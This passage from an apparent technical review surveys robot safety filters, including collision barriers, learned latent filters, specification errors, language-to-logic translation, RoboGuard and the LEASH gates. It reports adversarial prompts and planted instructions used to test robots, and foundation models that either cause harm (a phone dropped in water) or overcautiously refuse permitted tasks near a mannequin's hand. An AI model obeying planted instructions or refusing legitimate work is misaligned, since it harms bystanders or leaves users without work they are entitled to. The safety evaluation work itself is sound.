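AEGIS has no such bound. Its theorem guarantees that the gripper will not hit the obstacle, but the robot collided in 31% of the original test episodes. Hu and colleagues attribute these collisions to perception errors and to the unprotected parts of the arm, an explanation that closely matches the theorem's assumptions.

| Assumption or limit of the theorem | Reported cause of collisions |
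|---|---|
| The vision-language model names the right obstacle | It names the wrong object |
| The system locates the obstacle accurately | It places the obstacle wrongly in space |
| The ellipsoid encloses the whole obstacle | Filtering the depth data removes part of the obstacle |
| The theorem covers only the gripper | Another part of the arm hits something |

The third assumption conflicts with the design of AEGIS, which discards the outermost 20% of depth points. For a tall bottle, those points may well include the neck and the base, in which case the ellipsoid encloses all the remaining points but not the whole bottle.

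Hu and colleagues also plot the barrier value h during an episode, and it stays positive as the gripper passes the obstacle. This confirms that the quadratic program works. But the program computes h from the estimated ellipsoids, so h can stay positive while the gripper touches the real bottle.

### How much each error costs around a moving obstacle

Agarwal's study of a filter for the gripper, wrist and forearm measures these errors in the most detail. The simulated robot ran the π0.5 policy near an obstacle in six conditions, with 624 episodes in each. The obstacle stood still in one condition and moved at 5 cm per second in the other five. In three of those five, it moved away in one direction, by 50, 150 or 300 mm, and then stopped. In the remaining two, it shuttled back and forth over 300 mm or circled with a radius of 25 mm.

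| Obstacle | Collisions, no filter | Collisions, filter | Safe success, no filter | Safe success, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves away 300 mm | 46.0% | 22.4% | 42.1% | 56.4% |
| Moves away 150 mm | 53.0% | 24.5% | 39.6% | 49.0% |
| Moves away 50 mm | 72.8% | 25.3% | 23.9% | 44.1% |
| Shuttles over 300 mm | 59.6% | 36.5% | 37.2% | 51.9% |
| Circles at 25 mm | 78.8% | 33.7% | 18.6% | 48.7% |
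| Stands still | 83.5% | 21.2% | 14.7% | 52.4% |
| Average | 65.6% | 27.3% | 29.4% | 50.4% |

The filter was least effective against the obstacles that kept moving. Task success hardly changed, at 62.9% without the filter and 61.4% with it. The collision count includes any disturbance of more than a millimetre. If only recorded contacts between robot and obstacle are counted, the average falls from 53.9% to 13.2%.

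In the condition where the obstacle moves away by 300 mm, Agarwal replaced parts of the perception system with exact information from the simulator to find out where protection is lost.

| Information available to the filter | Collisions | Safe success |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 46.0% | 42.1% |
| Estimate frozen at the start | 30.3% | 45.5% |
| Estimated shape, tracked motion | 22.4% | 56.4% |
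| Estimated shape, exact motion | 20.2% | 60.9% |
| Exact shape and motion | 18.4% | 60.1% |

Freezing the estimate hurts performance the most. The frozen version also used a different phrase to find the obstacle, so its row doesn't isolate the effect of tracking. But in a separate comparison with the same phrase, tracking lowered collisions from 30.3% to between 22.8% and 24.8%.

Perfect perception lowers the collision rate only from 22.4% to 18.4%, so most of the remaining collisions must have other causes. The study lists several possible causes but doesn't measure how much each contributes. The filter doesn't protect the elbow or upper arm, and it only approximates how the forearm moves when the gripper follows a command. Its barrier condition has no term for the obstacle's speed. When the quadratic program has no solution, the filter executes the policy's original command.

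Agarwal ran two more tests on stationary scenes to measure how far off the position can be, first shifting only the filter's ellipsoid and then moving only the obstacle. The table shows how much of the filter's original reduction in collisions remained.

| Displacement | Ellipsoid shifted | Obstacle moved |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mm | 92.0% | 82.1% |
| 50 mm | 72.6% | 27.6% |

An error of 25 mm, slightly more than the median, is therefore tolerable on average. If an obstacle moves 50 mm after the filter has located it, most of the protection is lost.

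At these speeds, delay in updating the obstacle's position mattered less than error in the position itself. The filter updates the position every fifth command, four times a second, and the obstacle moves 12.5 mm between updates. Updating at every command brought no measurable benefit. Collisions rose clearly only when the interval reached 40 commands, during which the obstacle moves 10 cm. The tracker's position error was about 49 mm whatever the interval, so faster updates could not help much. Delay would matter more with a faster obstacle.

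Running the object detector repeatedly did not solve the problem either. The software accepted a new position only if it was within 50 mm of the last one, to avoid jumping to a different object. It accepted at least one new position in only 184 of the 624 episodes, and the collision rate stayed at 30.1%. When the obstacle stood still, repeated detection worsened results by 8.8 percentage points because the fitted shape kept changing.

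In six of the 624 episodes, the vision-language model gave the same plausible but wrong name for an obstacle, and the filter protected a different object. The overall collision rate was 22.4% with both the model's names and the correct ones, so an error that recurs whenever a particular object appears can go unnoticed in an average.

### Protecting the forearm and the rest of the body

A filter can model the glass perfectly and still omit part of the robot. When Agarwal extended protection from the gripper to the wrist and forearm, the rate of collisions with stationary obstacles fell from 31.3% to 25.2%. With exact information about the obstacle, it fell from 21.9% to 14.4%, so covering more of the arm helps more when perception is good.

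The extra protection did not significantly increase safe success, which was 51.6% before and 52.9% after. Many collisions turned into safe failures, in which the robot avoids the obstacle but doesn't finish its task. Safe failures made up 1.5% of episodes without a filter and 21.9% with the forearm protected. The remaining collisions were also milder. The unfiltered robot typically pushed the obstacle 148 mm, compared with 33 mm for the filtered one.

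Agarwal's test on a real arm covered only four placement tasks, such as putting a sugar cube in a cup. The filter cut the number of episodes with contact from 11 to 3 out of 16. The test is too small to show much about how much the filter hinders the task, but the drop in contacts is large.

*VLPSA* describes a filter that covers the whole arm and anything it holds, and replaces ellipsoids with a detailed map. It works as follows:

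1. Depth sensors record which small cubes of space contain something.
2. A program solves Poisson's equation, which also describes the temperature in an evenly heated room whose walls and furniture are kept at zero. The solution is zero at every surface and positive in free space, so it can serve as the barrier function h for obstacles of any shape.
3. The program places points all over the arm so that every part of its surface is within a distance ε of one, and enlarges the obstacles by ε to cover the gaps.
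4. When the gripper closes on an object, the program adds points on that object.
5. A quadratic program keeps h from falling too fast at any of the points.

Modelling shape more precisely increases the delay because each update takes longer. For a workspace 2.4 metres wide, an update takes 262 milliseconds with 1 cm cubes and 6.5 milliseconds with 3 cm cubes. A hand moving at 1 metre per second travels 26 cm during the slower update. The filter therefore uses small cubes only around the task and large ones elsewhere, so an update takes 8.5 milliseconds.

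The simulated tests used the same 1,600 SafeLIBERO episodes as AEGIS but a somewhat different definition of a collision. AEGIS received the correct name of the obstacle, so naming errors did not affect the results.

| Filter | No collision | Task completed | Safe success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.1% | 49.1% | 18.3% |
| AEGIS | 73.0% | 68.1% | 54.4% |
| Whole arm | 76.7% | 52.2% | 38.0% |
| Whole arm and held object | 91.2% | 55.5% | 52.1% |

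Most of the improvement over AEGIS came from modelling the held object. The full filter had a third as many collisions as AEGIS but about the same safe success. It did better on the Long tasks (50.2% against 26.0%) and worse on the Goal tasks (53.2% against 76.8%). Some failures occurred when the policy moved the robot towards an object that the filter blocked it from touching, and others when the robot needed a longer detour than the policy could plan.

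In *VLPSA*, collisions remained in 8.8% of episodes even though the simulated sensors had no noise. The paper attributes them to obstacles the cameras never captured, held objects that slipped in the gripper, and the simulator's simplified contact shapes, which sometimes disturbed the arm's motion.

Real sensors need further margins. To keep the arm from trying to avoid its own body, the filter deletes all readings close to the arm from the map, with an extra 2 cm to allow for movement during a scan, calibration drift and depth noise. An obstacle that starts inside this margin also disappears from the map. In a demonstration on a real Franka arm, the robot twice put a banana in a bowl while a person and a ball kept entering its workspace, but *VLPSA* reports no collision rates for the real arm. It also lists fast obstacles as a limitation, because the map shows them where they were a moment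 ago, and even with a perfect map the arm may be unable to move away fast enough.

### Learned models for spills and falling blocks

There is no usable equation for when a tilted cup of coffee will spill or a tower of wooden blocks will fall, so a latent safety filter learns to predict such events from recorded experience. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) presented this approach, which has three learned parts.

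A world model compresses each camera image into a list of numbers called a latent state, z, and predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. A classifier, trained on labelled examples, then gives each latent state a margin ℓ(z), which is negative if something has spilled or fallen. Finally, reinforcement learning inside the world model's predictions produces a value V(z) for each state:

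V(z) = min( ℓ(z), max over actions of V(z_next) )

V is the worst margin the robot will reach from now on if it acts as safely as possible. Suppose a cup is tilted but nothing has spilled, so the margin ℓ is 0.6. If even the best action leads to a state with a value of −0.1, V is also −0.1, and the robot can no longer avoid a spill. The filter executes the policy's action if the predicted next state has a value above a small threshold. Otherwise, it switches to a backup policy that was trained with V, using reinforcement learning, to choose the safest action.

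*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) tested a latent safety filter on a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without toppling the top one. The plain latent filter lowered failures from 41% to 30%. The survey *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* calls such filters indispensable for liquids and other contact that is hard to model, but describes them as empirical safeguards without strict guarantees.

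### Failure outside the training data

The training data cannot include every way a tower might fall, and a world model may wrongly predict a safe outcome in an unfamiliar situation. Seo and colleagues trained a world model on images of a small car but left out recordings of the car entering a forbidden region. When the model had to predict a drive into that region, the car in its prediction jumped to a safe place, so a filter that relies on this prediction would allow the drive.

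Their remedy, UNISafe, treats unfamiliar situations as failures. Several networks with different random starting parameters predict the next latent state. If their predictions disagree by more than a threshold, the filter gives the action a negative margin, as if it had toppled the tower. The measure of disagreement leaves out ordinary randomness, which all the networks predict alike. The table compares versions of the filter on the block task, each over 1,000 starting positions.

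| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Latent filter | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| UNISafe with a cruder measure of uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% |

UNISafe cut failures by a third compared with the plain filter, but it intervened in 38% of cases instead of 7%. The cruder measure, which does not separate randomness from unfamiliarity, reduced failures slightly further but left more than a quarter of the tasks unfinished.

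The filter depends heavily on the threshold. In a test with a simulated car, the calibrated filter recognised 95% of unsafe states. Raising the threshold by 0.3 lowered this to 43%. Seo and colleagues set the threshold by conformal prediction, choosing a value that few recordings outside the networks' training data exceed. This limits how often the filter mistakes a familiar situation for an unfamiliar one, but doesn't guarantee that it will recognise an unfamiliar one.

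UNISafe was also tested on a real arm playing Jenga, with 720 recorded attempts as training data. When 50 action sequences that had brought the tower down were replayed, UNISafe prevented more collapses than the plain filter.

Networks trained on the same data can also give the same wrong answer. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) simulated a car that moved 1.5 times as fast in a slippery zone as it had in training. The networks' disagreement stayed low throughout, and the car hit an obstacle whether it used UNISafe or the plain filter.

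Their own filter compares each prediction with what the camera shows next:

1. The world model predicts the next latent state, and the encoder computes the actual one from the new image.
2. The program records the distance between the two and uses recent distances to set a radius.
3. It searches all latent states within that radius of the next prediction for the one with the lowest value V.
4. If that value is too low, the backup policy takes over.

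The program adjusts the radius as the robot moves. Suppose 10% of prediction errors should exceed the radius. The program keeps a working rate, which starts at 10%, and uses it to pick the radius from past errors. After an error that exceeds the radius, it lowers the rate by 0.9 times a step size, which enlarges the next radius. After any other error, it raises the rate by 0.1 times the step size. In the slippery zone, the errors grew, so the radius did too, and the filter turned the car away in time.

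Cao and Bansal prove that, on most drives that resemble the calibration data, the share of errors outside the radius stays close to the target. This limits how often errors exceed the radius, but a measurement-robust barrier needs a bound that holds at every step, and the car could crash during one of the exceptions. The method also reacts only after it observes an error, so it would not detect a patch of ice before the car reached it. The filter does begin with the largest radius, which makes it cautious at first.

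Comparing predictions with images cannot help if the images lack the relevant information. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) describes two such cases with a cooking robot. An ordinary colour camera doesn't measure temperature, so the robot may not detect that a pan is overheating. The robot also can't predict a spill if it can't tell whether a bottle is full, although it can see the spill once it happens.

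The encoder can also discard information that the camera recorded. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) explains that a safe and an unsafe state can then share the same latent state, so the filter cannot tell them apart. It must either allow an action that leads to failure in the unsafe state or block the action even when it is harmless. Engineers can reduce the problem by training the world model to also predict safety labels, so that the latent state keeps more safety-relevant information. This training would still not let a robot infer a pan's temperature if nothing in the image depends on that temperature.

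## What happens when the specification is incomplete or wrong?

A filter enforces only the rules that people wrote for it, even if its model of the arm and the table is exact. If those rules leave something out or forbid the wrong thing, the robot can do damage while the filter works perfectly. Kim and colleagues count an omitted constraint as a safety failure in its own right, alongside hazardous instructions and misunderstood goals.

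### Five kinds of specification error

Suppose the arm again has to put a cup of water on a coaster without touching the wine glass.

The simplest error is a missing rule. If the specification has a rule protecting the glass but none for the laptop beside it, the arm may carry the full cup over the keyboard.

If a rule is mistranslated, the formula means something different from the sentence. Suppose a person wants the cup to end up on the coaster and stay there. If C means "the cup is on the coaster", the right formula is F(C ∧ G C), which requires the cup to be on the coaster at some moment and to stay there from then on. Moving one bracket gives F(C) ∧ G C, which requires the cup to be on the coaster from the start. The cup is still in the gripper then, so the robot violates this formula before it moves.

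Some rules depend on conditions that the robot can't sense. For example, the rule might be "Don't tilt the cup if it is full", but a camera that sees an opaque cup from the side can't show whether it is full. The program then has to use a default, and if the default is "empty", the rule never applies.

A rule that is too strict blocks harmless or necessary actions. If the coaster is 8 cm from the glass and the rule keeps the cup 10 cm away, the robot can never put the cup on the coaster. If someone asks for the wine glass itself, "never touch the glass" forbids every way of fetching it. Agarwal limits the arm filter to objects that the robot has no reason to touch, and points out that other tasks need more than a keep-out region. For fetching the glass, the rule would have to let the gripper close gently on the stem while keeping the forearm away.

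Rules that are reasonable on their own can also conflict. Suppose the cup must stay 10 cm from the glass and 15 cm from any hand. If a person reaches in and the cup ends up in a 20 cm gap between the hand and the glass, no position in the gap satisfies both rules, because together they require at least 25 cm.

Specification errors that make the admissible set too small are easier to notice than those that make it too large. If a rule is too strict or conflicts with another, the robot visibly stops or fails. But the robot can finish its task with a rule missing or never applied, and because the log shows no violation, nobody has a reason to look until something breaks. A mistranslated rule can make the set either too small or too large.

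### Translating sentences into formulas

Engineers can write temporal logic formulas by hand, and a format such as the task safety contract helps them organise the rules, although it can't show that the list is complete. Most people who use robots don't know temporal logic, so researchers have tried to translate ordinary sentences into formulas automatically.

Early neural translators needed thousands of sentences that people had paired with formulas, and the people made mistakes. In one dataset, an annotator described a blue room as purple. Pan, Chou and Berenson (2023), in *Data-Efficient Learning of Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translators*, reduced the human work to at most 12 annotations by starting from the formulas:

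1. A program fills templates with places and actions to list the possible formulas.
2. It turns each formula into stiff English, using fixed rules or a few descriptions written by people.
3. GPT-3 rephrases each sentence in ten ways.
4. A smaller language model, BART, learns to translate the rephrased sentences back into formulas.

During translation, a mask keeps BART's output within the list of possible formulas. The table shows how often the output matched the correct formula exactly.

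| Commands | At most 12 annotations | Full human dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Drone flights | 69.4% | 90.8% |
| Moving objects between rooms | 78.0% | 97.8% |
| Picking and placing | 81.5% | 96.0% |

Removing the mask lowered the figures in the middle column by less than two points. As with the text mask for robot commands, enforcing a valid form does little to make the content correct. The scoring was strict, counting a formula as wrong if its clauses came in a different order. Pan and colleagues assumed that every command has exactly one meaning and listed ambiguity as a problem for later work.

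A translator is more useful if it asks for help when it is unsure. Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ConformalNL2LTL*, build each formula one symbol at a time:

1. GPT-4o receives the command and the formula so far, and proposes the next symbol ten times.
2. A program discards badly formed answers, merges synonyms such as "car" and "vehicle", and calculates the share of each remaining answer.
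3. It keeps every answer whose share reaches a threshold. If only one is left, that symbol joins the formula.
4. If several are left, a second model, DeepSeek v3, answers the same question, and the program keeps only the answers that reach the threshold with both models.
5. If there are still several, a person chooses. If none is right, the translation stops.

The researchers set the threshold with conformal prediction, which UNISafe also uses to decide when a situation is unfamiliar. They take 200 commands with known formulas and, for each one, record the lowest share that either model gave to the correct symbol at any step. For a target of 95%, they set the threshold so that at least 191 of the 200 recorded shares reach it. If the threshold is 0.3, the program keeps every symbol that appears in at least three of ten valid answers.

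The table shows results first for delivery tasks like those used to set the threshold, then for unfamiliar kinds of task, such as relaying messages, answering people's questions and exploring.

| Target | Familiar: correct | Familiar: needed a person | Unfamiliar: correct | Unfamiliar: needed a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 94.4% | 0% | 79.5% | 3.5% |
| 97% | 96.8% | 2.5% | 80.5% | 4% |
| 99% | 99.2% | 4% | 84.5% | 6% |

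On familiar tasks, the method came very close to its targets. Without the second model, it needed human help with 30% to 36.5% of commands. In a separate test on 182 commands, always taking GPT-4o's most frequent answer produced the correct formula 87.4% of the time.

Most of the remaining errors were misplaced brackets, as in the coaster example. For a command to go to a monument, take a picture and stay there, GPT-4o wrote a formula that required the robot to be at the monument at all times.

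### What a stated success rate covers

Sundarsingh and colleagues prove that the translation succeeds with at least the target probability. The proof assumes that new commands come from the same distribution as the 200 calibration commands and that the person picks the right symbol whenever it is among the options.

The probability is an average over commands, so a 95% target can be met even if short commands almost always succeed and long ones fail much more often. Errors also accumulate across rules. If ten rules are translated independently, each with a 99% chance of being correct, the chance that all ten are correct is only about 90%.

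The guarantee no longer applies on unfamiliar tasks, and the method gave little warning of this. At the 99% target, the share of failed translations rose from under 1% to 15.5%, but the share of commands referred to a person rose only from 4% to 6%. The correct symbol was often missing from the answers the program kept, so asking a person to choose among them would not have helped.

Success also depends on whose reading of an ambiguous command counts as correct. One command told the robot to avoid a region until it reached a certain street "while delivering" a pass. This could mean that the delivery can start at any time, or only once the robot has reached the street. Sundarsingh and colleagues chose the first reading. A user who meant the second would get the wrong formula, but the test would count it as a success.

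None of these probabilities covers a rule that nobody stated. A perfect translation of "don't touch the wine glass" leaves the laptop unprotected.

### Applying general rules to a particular scene

Engineers can reduce the number of missing rules by writing general ones and letting a language model work out what they mean in each scene. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboGuard, a system that does this before it checks a plan. The general rules in its tests were to respect privacy, avoid physically harming anyone and stay out of potentially hazardous areas.

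1. The robot builds a map that lists regions, objects and the connections between them.
2. A language model receives the rules, the map and a list of the robot's functions, such as goto(destination).
3. It takes each rule in turn, reasons in writing about what the rule means for this map, and writes an LTL formula.
4. A program joins the formulas with "and".

The formulas can refer only to actions that the robot can perform at places on the map, such as goto(region_1), so a program can compare them directly with a plan. The language model doesn't receive the user's instructions, which makes it hard for a malicious user to manipulate the model into dropping a rule.

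In the cup example, an engineer might write "don't damage fragile objects". If the map shows a wine glass at the centre of the table, the model could write a formula that bans moving through the centre. If someone then replaces the glass with a vase, the model can write a new formula without the engineer's help.

RoboGuard's safety proof guarantees only that the final plan satisfies the formulas the model wrote, so Ravichandran and colleagues trace the remaining failures to how the model writes those formulas. They tested RoboGuard with prompts designed to make a robot do harm, such as finding a weapon or blocking an emergency exit. In an office building, 4.3% of these attacks succeeded, rising to 12.8% when the model wrote its formulas without reasoning first. It tended to miss rules that involved timing or subtle meanings, for example that a hammer can serve as a weapon.

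RoboGuard's rules also depend on what the robot's map contains. In one trial, a user told the robot to find a person and collide with them. The map was empty at first, so RoboGuard had no rule about people and let the robot explore. Once the robot had found a person and added them to the map, the model wrote a rule that prevented the collision. If the robot had mistaken the person for a coat stand, the model might not have written that rule.

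Other researchers keep the rules in ordinary language. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) use robot constitutions, lists of principles that a model applies when judging what a robot should do. They also created ASIMOV, a large set of safety questions with images and text. Their software generates constitutions and automatically amends both these and ones written by people, which can bring a model's answers closer to the correct ones.

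The amendments tend to make the rules more general, which makes them depend more on the model's judgement. "Keep electrical devices out of liquids" covers far more cases than a rule about phones and water, but a model still has to recognise that an object is electrical and that a bowl contains liquid.

### A phone in a bowl of water

ASIMOV tests judgements without making a robot carry them out. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces RoboRisk, a benchmark in which a robot arm performs every task, 92 in simulation and 13 on a physical arm. In its central example, the arm puts a phone into a bowl of water. The path can be free of collisions, so a filter that checks only distances would allow it. Researchers call this a semantic hazard because the danger comes from what the objects are.

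The tasks fall into five groups:

| What the robot must do | Simulated tasks | Physical tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse a harmful task | 29 | 3 | The user asks it to put a phone in water |
| Repair an unsafe plan | 21 | 4 | A laptop lies between a cup and its coaster |
| React to a new hazard | 15 | 2 | A cat jumps into the basket meant for a dumbbell |
| Ignore planted instructions | 12 | 2 | A note tells it to put a power bank in water |
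| Remember earlier facts | 15 | 2 | The user asks for a pan that was recently heated |

In the hot pan example, the specification uses a term, "hot", that the robot can't sense, but the robot can infer that the pan is hot if it remembers that the pan was heated.

Zhu and colleagues had six foundation models (large general-purpose models) control a robot arm directly. The share of runs that ended in harm ranged from 9.06% for Gemini 4 Argon in simulation to 76.92%, or 10 of 13 runs, for Grok 4.7 on the physical arm. Either model's rate might differ in the other setting.

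Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol dropped a phone into water, and GPT-6 Astra carried a cup of milk over a power strip. The models had the most trouble repairing unsafe plans. In simulation, 32% of GPT-6 Astra's runs on these tasks were harmful, compared with 2% when a new hazard appeared and none when the robot had to remember a fact or ignore a planted instruction. Without written safety rules, the models seldom planned a safe detour.

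### Three gates and a written policy

To reduce these harms, Zhu and colleagues built LEASH, which combines a safety policy with three checks, called gates. The policy has 13 rules in plain English, including one that forbids carrying open containers of liquid over objects that must stay dry.

The gates use a fast decision model, which answers a fixed question with a score instead of text. It receives the policy, the current camera images and the item to be judged, and returns a safety score between 0 and 1. The default model is Jev.

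1. The task gate judges the instruction. If the score is 0.5 or lower, the task ends.
2. The action gate judges each action that the foundation model proposes. If the score is 0.5 or lower, the foundation model has to propose something else or stop.
3. The commit gate pauses a longer movement just before the gripper opens or the arm pours, since these steps may be irreversible. It blocks the step if the score is 0.3 or lower.

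In the laptop task, the instruction to put the cup on the coaster passed the task gate. The action gate blocked a direct route over the laptop, and the foundation model proposed a detour. The commit gate then checked that the cup was above the coaster before the gripper let go.

Each check takes about two seconds. On average, LEASH lengthened a run by 1.7%, and the gates made up 0.7% of its cost. The table compares runs without and with LEASH. Simulated results are percentages of 276 runs, and physical results are counts out of 13.

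| Foundation model | Simulation: harm | Simulation: safe success | Physical: harm | Physical: safe success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.2% → 0% | 79.0% → 80.8% | 2 → 0 | 9 → 11 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.5% → 1.4% | 72.1% → 78.6% | 5 → 0 | 6 → 11 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.1% → 5.8% | 75.0% → 79.7% | 2 → 0 | 8 → 11 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.2% → 12.7% | 23.2% → 51.1% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | – | 3 → 0 | 7 → 11 |
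| Grok 4.7 | – | – | 10 → 5 | 3 → 7 |

Harm fell for every model in every setting. The physical results are encouraging but few. A robot that did harm in 20% of runs would still have about a one in twenty chance of completing 13 runs without harm. Some of the remaining harm with GPT-6 Luna and Grok 4.7 came from unsteady movements, such as striking the table, which a judgement about meaning can't prevent.

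The gains in safe success come partly from the scoring, which counts refusing a harmful task as a success. When the refusal tasks are excluded, GPT-6 Astra's safe success in simulation was lower with LEASH (72.0%) than without it (74.6%). On the memory tasks, it fell from 67% to 49% with LEASH.

### How much the gates contribute

The runs without LEASH had neither the gates nor the written policy, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Based on the logs, the policy seems to matter more. In simulation, Jev's task gate blocked only about half of the unsafe tasks. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, which had received the policy, refused all the remaining harmful requests in the refusal group.

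The task gate made the right decision in 81% of simulated cases, but a gate that approved everything would have scored about 62%, because most of the tasks were acceptable. On the physical arm, approving everything would have scored 67%. Jev scored 67% with GPT-6.1 Sol and 73% with GPT-6 Astra, so it can have blocked very little there.

The action and commit gates look much better, since more than 99.9% of the steps they approved for the same two models were safe. But these models rarely proposed anything harmful once they had the policy. When GPT-6 Luna controlled the arm, between 25 and 33 unsafe actions passed the action gate, depending on the decision model. Nobody knows how many of the blocked actions were harmless, because the robot never carried them out.

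LEASH's main advantage is that nobody has to define "electrical device" or "liquid" in code. Its simulated tasks pair a hair dryer with a basin of water, a games controller with juice and an e-reader with milk, and one sentence in the policy covers them all. A formula could ban the same combinations with certainty, but only if the objects had already been classified correctly.

In exchange, there is no proof that the gates' decisions are correct. A score of 0.9 doesn't mean that the action is safe nine times out of ten, and the score comes with no reason that an engineer could check. The foundation model can also fail to follow the policy, as Gemini 4 Argon sometimes appeared to do. When that happened, a wrong approval by the gate could directly cause harm.

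The experiments also give only limited evidence about hazards that nobody anticipated. The policy has rules about heating appliances, items for infants, medication limits and allergies, and RoboRisk has a group of tasks on each. The results therefore show that the models can apply a written rule to many objects. A fairer test of unforeseen hazards would use a policy written by people who had not seen the tasks.

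Foundation models can also follow restrictive rules that nobody wrote into the policy. With LEASH, four models each completed 11 of the 13 physical tasks safely, but all four failed to move a cleaver around a person's hand or place a knife beside one. A mannequin's arm stood in for the person, and when the researchers replaced it with a phone or a power strip, the models started work at once. In simulation, GPT-6 Astra usually managed similar tasks even without LEASH. Zhu and colleagues suspect that built-in safety rules make the models too cautious around people. Engineers can't read or edit such a rule as they could a line in the policy.

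### The rule that counts as a collision

Researchers also need a specification to measure safety, and their choice affects the results. The arm filter cut collisions by 58% under Agarwal's rule that an obstacle may not move more than a millimetre, but by 76% when collisions were judged by recorded contact alone.

The gap arises because the filter is better at preventing contact than at preventing slight disturbances, which can happen without the arm touching the obstacle. Among episodes that broke the one-millimetre rule, 82% included a recorded contact without the filter, compared with 48% with it. The four systems that Agarwal compared ranked in the same order under both measures.

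Agarwal also tried a limit of 10 mm on stationary obstacles but did not publish full collision rates for it. More than nine in ten of the unfiltered collisions exceeded this limit, so the unfiltered rate would still be at least about 75%, down from 83%. Under the limit, the benefit of protecting the wrist and forearm as well as the gripper fell from 6.1 to 5.1 percentage points.

RoboRisk defines harm much more broadly. It counts a run as harmful if the cup passes over the laptop, even if nothing spills, and in a refusal task it counts any attempt to grasp the dangerous object. The same pass over the laptop would count as collision-free under all three of Agarwal's measures.

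A strict definition of harm still needs to be paired with a measure of success, since a robot can avoid harm by doing very little. Zhu and colleagues also tested the Dream API, a commercial robot-control service, on 13 adapted tasks. It caused no harm in 39 runs but succeeded safely in only 11. Nine of those were refusals of harmful tasks, and it never completed a task that required a safe detour.
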